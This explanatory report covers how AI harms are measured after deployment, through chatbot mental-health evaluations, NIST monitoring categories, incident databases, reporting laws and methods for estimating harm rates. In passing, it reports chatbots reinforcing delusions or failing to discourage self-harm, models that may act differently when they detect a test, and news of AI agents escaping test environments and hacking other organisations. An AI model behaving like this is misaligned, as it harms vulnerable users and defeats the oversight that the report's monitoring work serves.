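# Tracking the Impacts of AI over Time, and Outside Access to Models for Checking Their Failures

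## What it means to measure the impact of an AI system

The impact of an AI system is any change in people's lives, good or bad, that the system causes. Once a system is in use, people who study its impact gather reports of problems, records of how people use the product, surveys, public statistics, and the results of tests that outsiders run. Similar follow-up of medicines after approval and of car models after sale began earlier. The methods for AI are still new, and the companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence. A large part of the subject therefore concerns which claims about AI's effects can be verified, by whom, and with what data.

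Anyone investigating whether chatbots are becoming safer for people in mental distress will soon find test scores, news stories and company statements, but these are evidence about different things.

The test score comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants released since May 2024. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between these models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and looked for 14 behaviours in the replies. Newer models did much better when the user was obviously in crisis, but they still sometimes responded badly when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. The news site Axios, in *Study* (2026), reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. For example, a model might urge the user to seek support but still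 write the suicide-themed story. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how many real people were harmed.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and found no steady improvement with newer models. Among OpenAI's models, the share of replies with delusional content rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Whether a newer model is safer depends on which two models one compares, and also on the subject matter. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) pointed out that most earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies and left out the wider range of conversations about mental health.

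The NPR news story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether she would have lived without the chatbot. But no test of the chatbot's replies could have revealed that she was hiding these thoughts from the people around her, because that happened outside the chat.

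In the company statement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own guidelines by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. It also estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Only OpenAI could have produced these numbers, because they depend on live traffic. But OpenAI also wrote the guidelines and chose the earlier version to compare against, and it warned that future measurements might not be comparable. The drop in bad replies also doesn't show what the people who received them went on to do.

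Statements about product features need the same care. In 2026 OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that setting it up could be difficult for a person in crisis. The feature exists, but whether it helps anyone depends on whether people in trouble can get to it.

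### The basic terms

A harm is a bad impact on a person, group, property or right. The usual reference for events that involve harm is *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be an injury to someone's health, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. Experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months before settling on these definitions, according to the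 OECD article *Name it to tame it*.

The definition depends heavily on the word "indirectly". A simulated conversation in which a model helps to write a farewell note injures nobody, so Transluce measured hazard. Rottenberg's death may be an incident, but calling it one requires a judgement about cause, and two careful people with the same transcript could disagree. The definition also covers only harm. If a chatbot persuades someone to ring a friend, that is an impact too, but no incident database (a public collection of incident reports) will have an entry for it.

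Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as conversations held or miles driven, and harm per exposure is the amount of harm divided by that number. If use of a chatbot doubles while the harm per conversation halves, the chatbot is safer per conversation but harms as many people as before. ChatGPT has so many users that even small rates matter. OpenAI put its weekly users at more than one billion in September 2026, and 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million people. This figure is rough because the percentage is from October 2025 and may have changed since.

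The figure of 1.5 million people doesn't measure the chatbot's impact, because many of these users would have had suicidal thoughts anyway. Measuring impact requires a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the AI system. A person who types out a suicidal thought might otherwise have called a helpline, told a friend, or told nobody, and the chatbot's impact is the difference between what followed and what would have followed without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to one person, but researchers can sometimes estimate it for large groups by comparing people who used the system with similar people who did not.

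### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside testers test it on chosen inputs in a controlled setting. Post-deployment monitoring measures the system after people start using it. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) regard pre-release tests as valuable but argue that they cannot account for what happens in real use.

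One reason is that an AI system can answer the same question differently each time, so a single good reply proves little. Harvard's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, after 13 clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. The chatbots declined to answer the very high-risk questions every time. That is somewhat reassuring, but if a chatbot gave a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a run of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of catching it. A product with a billion weekly users could still produce such answers every day.

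Real users also behave in ways that are hard to reproduce in tests. People talk to chatbots for weeks, and long histories change the replies. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to a conversation, a model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm after the user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Their main test still used excerpts of at most 20 messages, because longer ones cost far more to run and the team could not reliably remove identifying details from them. Models can also sometimes detect a test, so Rao and colleagues suspect that models behave differently once in use.

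The product people use also includes more than the model. When Moore and colleagues put the old conversations to GPT-4o again, 50.3% of its replies had delusional content, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. The team suggests that the original chatbot may have had things their replay lacked, such as hidden instructions from the company or a memory of past chats, and that their test may therefore understate the problem in some real products. The gap can't be used to measure how much those missing parts matter, because the team picked these passages for their harmful replies, and fresh replies would probably look milder even if the system were identical. Transluce could study this more directly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to examine how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces (APIs) that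 most outside testers use.

AI systems also change over time. A test result applies to one model version, meaning one fixed set of weights and settings, but a product name can cover many versions. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Results from testing "GPT-5" that summer would have been badly out of date by the autumn, in this case understating the model's compliance. A system's users change too. One participant in a NIST workshop remarked that it "changes the stakes" whether the users are children, care homes or doctors.

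Testing is still necessary. Testers can find faults before they hurt anyone, give every model the same inputs, and study many examples of rare events. Rare events are hard to measure through monitoring, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is right 99% of the time, screening 10,000 people will flag the one who is ill and about 100 who are not. A company that scans ordinary conversations for signs of psychosis has the same problem, and small changes in its detection method can change the reported rate a lot.

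In practice, each activity can improve the other. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more like real ones.

### Who holds which information

The developer is the organisation that builds a model, and the deployer is the one that uses it on other people. One company does both for ChatGPT, but when a hospital buys a model to sort incoming patients, the hospital is the deployer, and each has different evidence of the model's impact. The developer has logs of the use that passes through its own servers and knows which model version ran on which day, but does not see what happens after a conversation ends. The hospital sees outcomes, such as whether a patient it sent home came back sicker, but may not know that its supplier has changed the model. The patient knows what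 happened to them but may not know that an AI system was involved.

Outside researchers mostly have the outputs they can get from a model themselves and whatever journalists uncover. One way around this is to ask affected users for their transcripts, as Moore and colleagues did. The 391,562 messages they drew on give a lot of detail about very few people, all of whom had reported harm, so they cannot show how common such harm is among users in general.

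These parties share information poorly. Some of the obstacles that Rao and colleagues collected come from self-interest, since companies fear legal exposure, guard trade secrets and gain little by reporting incidents. Others protect users. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and even a log without names can identify someone through its timestamps and details. Some systems may have no central log to share. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor that use or take the model back.

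Who can check the evidence on chatbots and distress depends on who has access to the material behind it. An outsider cannot confirm OpenAI's figure of 65% to 80% without its traffic data and its guidelines for grading replies. Other researchers could repeat Transluce's simulations if they had its evaluation tools, which it planned to make public by the end of 2026. A reporter can compare a family's account with the chat transcript if the family has it and agrees to share it.

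### The NIST monitoring categories

The idea that governments should collect such information themselves goes back at least to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). It proposed that governments build the capacity to measure AI's capabilities and impacts systematically, doing some of the work in-house and paying outside bodies for the rest. Whittlestone and Clark worried that governments knew too little about AI and learned it too late. They expected private interests to exploit the lack of measurement to deploy technology that harmed others, and governments to lack the tools to respond. As well as harms, the proposal covered a country's competitiveness, which would be assessed partly by counting research publications by place.

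Their paper was one of five with which Rao and colleagues started the literature review for NIST AI 800-4, a report NIST published in March 2026. They did the work at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The team first gathered 23 papers and drafted monitoring categories, partly by using three language models to sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium, and revised the categories based on what participants said. The review grew to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way, which produced six categories.

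| Category | What it measures | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare outputs with are often missing |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Little is known about who the users are or what they intend |
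| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it is under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide downstream effects | Metrics for benefits to people are lacking |

The authors concede that the categories overlap. A chatbot that flatters a delusional user could come under functionality or human factors, and a lawyer might also put it under compliance. Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, which the authors say may mean that researchers have neglected the topic.

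Their main finding is that everyone they consulted agrees on the need for monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor or how. The evidence is a record of opinion, drawn from notes taken at unrecorded workshops and from papers published by June 2025. It is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence of how much monitoring AI companies do in private, which they had little reason to describe to outsiders.

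The report's scope is also narrower than the name of its sixth category suggests. Rao and colleagues covered only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators, economic trends and the spread of AI models. Their definition of monitoring would include a developer tracking how often its chatbot encouraged self-harm, but not a health ministry looking for a change in the national suicide rate.

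## How AI incidents are reported and recorded

On 2 September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that the group had been creating profiles on dating apps since 2022 and had allegedly used voice cloning to cheat more than 20,000 people out of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). The scam now has an entry in two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Human editors run the AIID, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, while AIM relies mostly on language models.

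### One scam in two databases

Neither collection could include the scam until someone published something about it. The victims presumably knew much earlier that they had lost money, but some may never have suspected that the voice on the phone was synthetic. The use of AI became news through the prosecutors' statement, about four years after the scheme began.

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and an editor then decides whether it qualifies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This is looser than the OECD's definition. An allegation is enough, and so is a near miss, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8). The Taiwanese scam became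 Incident 1824, with the word "allegedly" in its title. The database's home page dated the report 14 November, ten weeks after the indictment.

If several news stories cover the same event, the AIID's editors file them under one incident ID. This is easy for a single fraud trial but much harder when one product fails many people in the same way. Several crashes may involve the same car model and software, and the published reports may lack the technical detail needed to distinguish one fault from another. A popular chatbot can give thousands of users the same kind of false answer. For such cases, the AIID uses the term "variant" to mean an event that shares its causes, type of harm and AI system with an incident already on file.

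The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model (GPT-4o mini) discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the title and summary and assign the labels. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether any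 of them belongs with the new one.

All this happens within about four days of the event, so the monitor probably recorded the Taiwanese scam many weeks before the AIID did. The monitor's entry, which OECD software dated 2 September, labels the harm as economic and the victims as the general public. The text is a little careless, presenting the prosecutors' allegations as fact and saying that 57 people were arrested when the news agency reported 57 indicted. It also says that the gang abused its own workers. The model left this out of the harm label on the ground that the AI had not directly caused the abuse, which seems right.

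Other entries have worse problems, including inconsistent classification. On 5 December 2026 the monitor listed a case in Taiwan in which a scammer had targeted an 81-year-old man with AI-generated photos. The model classified it as an incident, although bank staff and police stepped in and the man lost nothing. In September it had given the hazard label to a foiled school attack in Argentina that a teenager had planned with ChatGPT, because nobody was harmed. Both cases would be hazards under the OECD's definitions.

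The software sometimes creates duplicate entries for one event and sometimes merges separate events into one entry. Two entries dated 4 December cover the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. An entry from 1 December combines a British test, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, with a real breach of Canadian government networks. The Canadian breach also has its own entry on the OECD list. The four-day window causes further duplicates, because the software is likely to treat an article published after it as a new event. If a court convicts the Taiwanese gang next year, the monitor could well record the verdict as another incident.

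### How large the collections are

The monitor held about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. That is roughly 33 new entries a day, although a few may be older events, since the OECD has been reprocessing entries from before November 2024. At this pace, the monitor grows about as much in a week as the AIID did between the start of August and mid-November.

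The AIID is also growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly review by one of the database's editors, covered 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025. The figure stayed near that level for two quarters, then rose to 148 for May to July 2026. By 16 November 2026, the highest ID on the home page was 1828, 210 above the last one in the May to July review. The database holds more reports than incidents because many incidents have several reports. Its founder, Sean McGregor, told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that the total was 6,173 reports (*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor, 2026).

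The two totals measure different things. Of the 17 newest complete entries in the monitor on 5 December, 11 were hazards, and several of these were only warnings. One was about the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service speaking about catastrophic risks from AI, and another was about Bill Gates urging the US Congress to regulate AI. An AIID editor would probably reject such stories because they contain no event in which a particular system harmed or nearly harmed anyone.

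Neither total shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous, which the next section discusses. The AIID's growth also depends on what its editors choose to look for. The batch of 148 included 15 incidents from Kosovo, about a tenth of the batch, though the country has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election prompted a search through older local coverage. This suggests that similar searches elsewhere would find many more incidents.

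### What a record should contain

To learn from an incident, an engineer needs to know which system failed, how, and whether anyone has fixed it. A regulator also needs to know who deployed the system and how many people it harmed. The main attempt at a standard form is *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which the OECD published in March 2025. The team collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls, and kept 29, of which only seven are mandatory. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the sources, and the team included the other 19 to fill gaps.

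The table sets the fields that a useful record needs against the framework, and against what the monitor holds on the Taiwanese scam.

| Field | Status in the OECD framework | Monitor's entry on the scam |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Optional | "AI voice-changing" and deepfake technologies, with no product or version |
| Developer and deployer | Optional, with one question for both | An unnamed criminal syndicate |
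| What happened | Mandatory | A machine-written summary |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Economic or property |
| Severity | Mandatory | No grade shown |
| People affected | Optional | General public, more than 20,000 victims |
| Date of the event | Optional | 2 September 2026, the day of the indictment |
| Date of the report | No field | No separate date |
| Cause | Mandatory only as the AI system's link to the event | The software helped the gang to pose as women |
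| Remedy | Optional | Arrests and seized assets |
| Near miss or not | No separate option; "hazard" comes closest | Does not apply |

A report could therefore satisfy the framework without saying which system was involved, who ran it, or when and where the event took place. The other mandatory fields are a title, supporting material and details of the person submitting the report. It is sensible to require so little because the form is meant for anyone, and someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which version they were using. That reason does not apply to a company reporting on its own product. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting an authority that adopts the framework make more of the fields mandatory.

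The most detailed scheme in use with the AIID is the AI Harm Taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It has 70 criteria, covering the system, the sector, the organisations involved, places, dates and types of harm. It separates tangible harms from intangible ones, and harms that have happened from harms that may happen later. A second scheme, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers causes. It records what the system was for, what technique it used and what probably went wrong, and annotators can mark how confident they are in each answer.

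Labelling incidents in this detail takes a lot of labour. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database in 2024, it had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had labels for causes. The CSET labels were meant more as a demonstration than as a complete index, but anyone who wants to count harms by type has to work with a fraction of the records. Researchers at MIT are trying to fill the gap with language models. Their *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that labels AIID reports under five taxonomies, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

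Labels cannot supply facts that the original reports leave out. Paeth and colleagues say that editors are often unsure of an incident's cause, the extent and severity of the harm, and the technical details of the system. The system's version is probably missing most often, since victims and journalists usually cannot see it. At least three incidents in the AIID's May to July batch also had no date, and others were years old, including one about an earthquake warning system that had underestimated a disaster in Turkey in February 2023.

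Outsiders need the missing fields to check a company's claim to have fixed a problem. If an incident is recorded only as "ChatGPT" giving dangerous advice in the spring, nobody can rerun the conversation on the right version. The OECD framework has an optional field for the steps to reproduce an incident. This field would be most useful for software faults, but only if the record also included the version.

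### What news-based records miss

Some harms never take the form of an event that a news story can report. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations left many families in severe financial trouble, and the authorities took many children into foster care. Paeth and colleagues use the scandal to show how hard it is to record a slow harm in a database. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and harm to a child who grew up in care has no obvious end date. An editor must also choose between recording one incident for the whole scandal and one for every family, a choice that changes the count for the same harm by a factor of thousands.

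Diffuse harms are even harder to report. If a recommendation system makes millions of people slightly worse informed, no single user has a specific incident to describe, and perhaps none has suffered measurable harm. The AIID accepts such cases, but its editors consider them the hardest to analyse and to compare with others.

Many people do not know that an AI system has affected them. For example, a 2026 AIID entry records an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants for employers. A rejected applicant who doesn't know about the scoring has no reason to report it. Other people know what happened but keep quiet out of shame or because the matter is private, as victims of romance scams and sexual deepfakes probably often do. Cases that end up in court or involve somebody famous are overrepresented in the records.

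Language also affects which incidents get recorded. In early 2026 the AIID's editors searched Balkan news for incidents they had missed, and the AI Incident Database (2026) asked readers for more reports from sources outside the English-speaking world. The OECD's automation is an advantage here. On 4 and 5 December its monitor picked up exam cheating in South Korea, a copied dress design in Vietnam and phishing emails in Hungary. But it draws on well-known outlets and gives priority to those that rank highly in their own country, so it would probably miss a story carried only by a village paper or a Facebook group.

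The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by regulators. These would help with private harms that reach a court or an official, but would do little for diffuse harms.

### What the law requires companies to report

Companies could fill some of these gaps from their own logs and complaints, and a few governments now require them to report the worst cases. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. China's 2023 rule requires companies to give users a way to report problems and requires the companies themselves to report illegal content to the government, so it is as much about censorship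 as about safety. New York followed in December 2025, when its governor signed the RAISE Act.

The European and American rules cover different companies and set different thresholds.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants | A death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The national market surveillance authority, within 15 days (10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | No public register of incidents |
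| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones | A serious incident | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No public register of incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | The state Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
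| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents linked to catastrophic harm | The state, within 72 hours | Annual reports from a new oversight office |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York set 1 January 2027 for the RAISE Act. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The start date for Article 73 is less certain. It was originally August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

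The thresholds leave out most of what the AIID records. Even in California, the Taiwanese gang's US$28 million fraud would have fallen far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is at least a billion dollars of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. Voice-changing software is unlikely to count as high-risk in Europe. The suicide of one user after long conversations with a chatbot would normally fall outside SB 53 too, although it might count as a serious incident under Article 55 if a regulator accepted that the model had contributed to the death.

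Outsiders also gain little from a report that only officials read. In early December 2026 the monitor recorded news that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies had reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission can demand details of what happened, but everyone else depends on what the companies and the press choose to publish.

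The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

The AIID's founders expected companies and governments to build and share their own incident collections. After eight years, that has mostly not happened, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this largely to liability law. To win damages, a plaintiff has to establish a harm. If a company writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone, the account can help establish that harm, and the plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's records. The people best placed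 to understand a failure therefore have a strong reason not to write it down.

McGregor thinks the danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending the result. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability claims. Companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

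This account rests on McGregor's experience of the field, not a survey of companies, but it fits what participants told NIST about fear of legal exposure. Some advocates of reporting disagree that it would increase legal risk. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a well-designed system would reduce the risk, because a company that had learned from reported incidents and improved its product could show a court that it had acted reasonably. That would help a company that fixes the faults it finds, but if a company logged a fault and shipped the product anyway, the log would be very damaging evidence against it.

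McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, in which the AI system is the target of an attack. Companies already share information about software vulnerabilities through established channels, which makes their products safer without giving plaintiffs evidence of injury. Once an agency has the staff and routines in place, it could move on to other harms. In the slides for the NIST workshop, McGregor argued that misuse is also a security matter wherever a company has put up guardrails, because a user who gets around a hosted model's refusal has breached the system.

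Even with that extension, a security-first register would miss a chatbot that encourages a delusion in an ordinary conversation, because nobody has attacked anything. McGregor accepts this gap in order to get started. The advice to companies is to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding liability, which may well make products safer while leaving outsiders with no more evidence than before.

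Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, excluding security incidents. They think sharing security vulnerabilities carries its own risks, because attackers can use the information, whereas sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. They argue for wide coverage, meaning that many kinds of people can report and have several channels for doing so, but they do not call for a law requiring every AI incident to be reported.

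The evidence for wide coverage comes from older industries. In the fuller version of the paper, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had filed. The pesticide reporting network includes farm workers, poison control centres, hospitals and state governments. Knowledge of AI harms is similarly scattered among developers, deployers and users. But a bird strike is much easier to recognise than a chatbot's part in someone's breakdown, so AI reporting is unlikely to approach 91%.

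Most supporters of mandatory reporting would limit it to certain events. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and would leave near misses to voluntary reporting. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET brief, proposes a similar mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and yield information of little use. Thierer preferred a narrow focus on critical incidents and doubted that a proposal exposing companies to litigation could pass. The two sides differ less over the gravest events than over the ordinary harms that fill the AIID, where a mandate would cover far more cases and cost far more to run.

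Aviation separates the people who learn from incident reports from those who impose penalties, because a pilot who expects a fine will not volunteer a mistake. Wei and Heim found few systems that combined these roles. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, handed its voluntary reporting system to the space agency NASA, which has no power over them. NASA can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Companies are unlikely to volunteer accounts of chatbot harms without such promises, though a register of security flaws could probably manage without them.

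## Turning incident counts into rates of harm

The quarterly number of new incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose by almost half between late 2025 and mid-2026. AI might have become more dangerous in the meantime. People might also have used it more, or reporters and editors might have looked harder for trouble. A count of reports mixes these possibilities together, roughly like this:

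reported incidents ≈ exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm is reported

Suppose that use of AI tripled, each use became half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harms reported stayed the same. Reports would rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5) even though each use had become safer. They would rise by the same amount if use and safety didn't change but the share of harms reported grew from 2% to 3%. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs an estimate of AI use from a source other than the incident database, and a reason to think that reporting habits didn't change.

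In 2026, two research teams used public data to try to turn incident counts into rates of harm. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database (AIID) belonged to both teams, and both warned against treating raw totals from incident databases as a measure of danger.

### From a question to a trajectory

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) borrows from epidemiology, which has long had to estimate disease rates from incomplete case reports. The analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject (who or what is at risk), O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe. The initials spell SORT. One of the paper's questions is how many incidents of injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

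Settling the wording this early prevents a lot of confusion. A count of teenagers who attempt suicide after using a companion chatbot and a count of bad chatbot replies about suicide could both go under the heading "chatbots and suicide", but they need different data, and one could fall while the other rose.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two successive periods. The method has four tiers of evidence:

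- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source, such as a register of crash reports, gives the number directly.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst pieces together an estimate from partial sources.
- **Tier 3:** experts suggest a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** the analyst abstains, because the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom (two orders of magnitude) or the experts cannot agree.

Confidence in the answer equals confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows where a government lacks data.

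Incident databases provide only a lower bound here, on the reasoning that the true amount of harm cannot be lower than the amount on record. A language model reads each database entry, judges whether it fits the question and estimates how many instances of the harm the entry describes. In a small check, the model's answers matched those of human raters about as well as the raters' answers matched each other, but only three or four people rated entries for each question.

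Comparing the trends in harm and exposure places the question in one of four categories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Investigate causes urgently and perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the smaller group still exposed |
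| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep up whatever worked |

If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, the question is "unclassifiable". The categories give only a direction, not a size, so a "mitigating" harm can be very large and still growing. They also don't compare the harm with what would have happened without AI. For example, a self-driving car that crashes may have replaced a human driver who would have crashed more often.

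Self-driving cars suit the method well, because American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Its records show 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, though some crashes may appear more than once. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Although the number of incidents nearly doubled, the rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.4.

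The mileage is less certain than the crash count. For 2025, the team had to work from an industry association's older totals and from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, that its cars had passed 100 million and 200 million miles. They estimated Waymo's share of all self-driving miles by averaging two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 incidents per million miles. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion that the rate fell looks fairly safe.

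### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

The paper's main example has much weaker data. It concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to count how many of these conversations each calendar year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. A bad reply counts whether or not anyone came to harm afterwards.

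Incident databases were little help in estimating a trend. A search of the OECD's monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AIID, the language model found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and it estimated that these covered two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that increase came from two entries about large groups, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The team's procedure is to give no estimate when either year has fewer than three full matches, so the team could not use the AIID to estimate a trend.

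Mengesha and colleagues instead used published figures on chatbot use. They started by taking the 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who are in the United States, then scaled that number up to cover other chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic.

| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US weekly users of all chatbots | About 34 million in January | About 243 million by December |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm, at 0.15% of users a week | About 4 million | About 12 million |
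| Assumed share with bad replies | 60% | 60% until July, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |
| Conversations with bad replies | About 2.4 million | About 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 |

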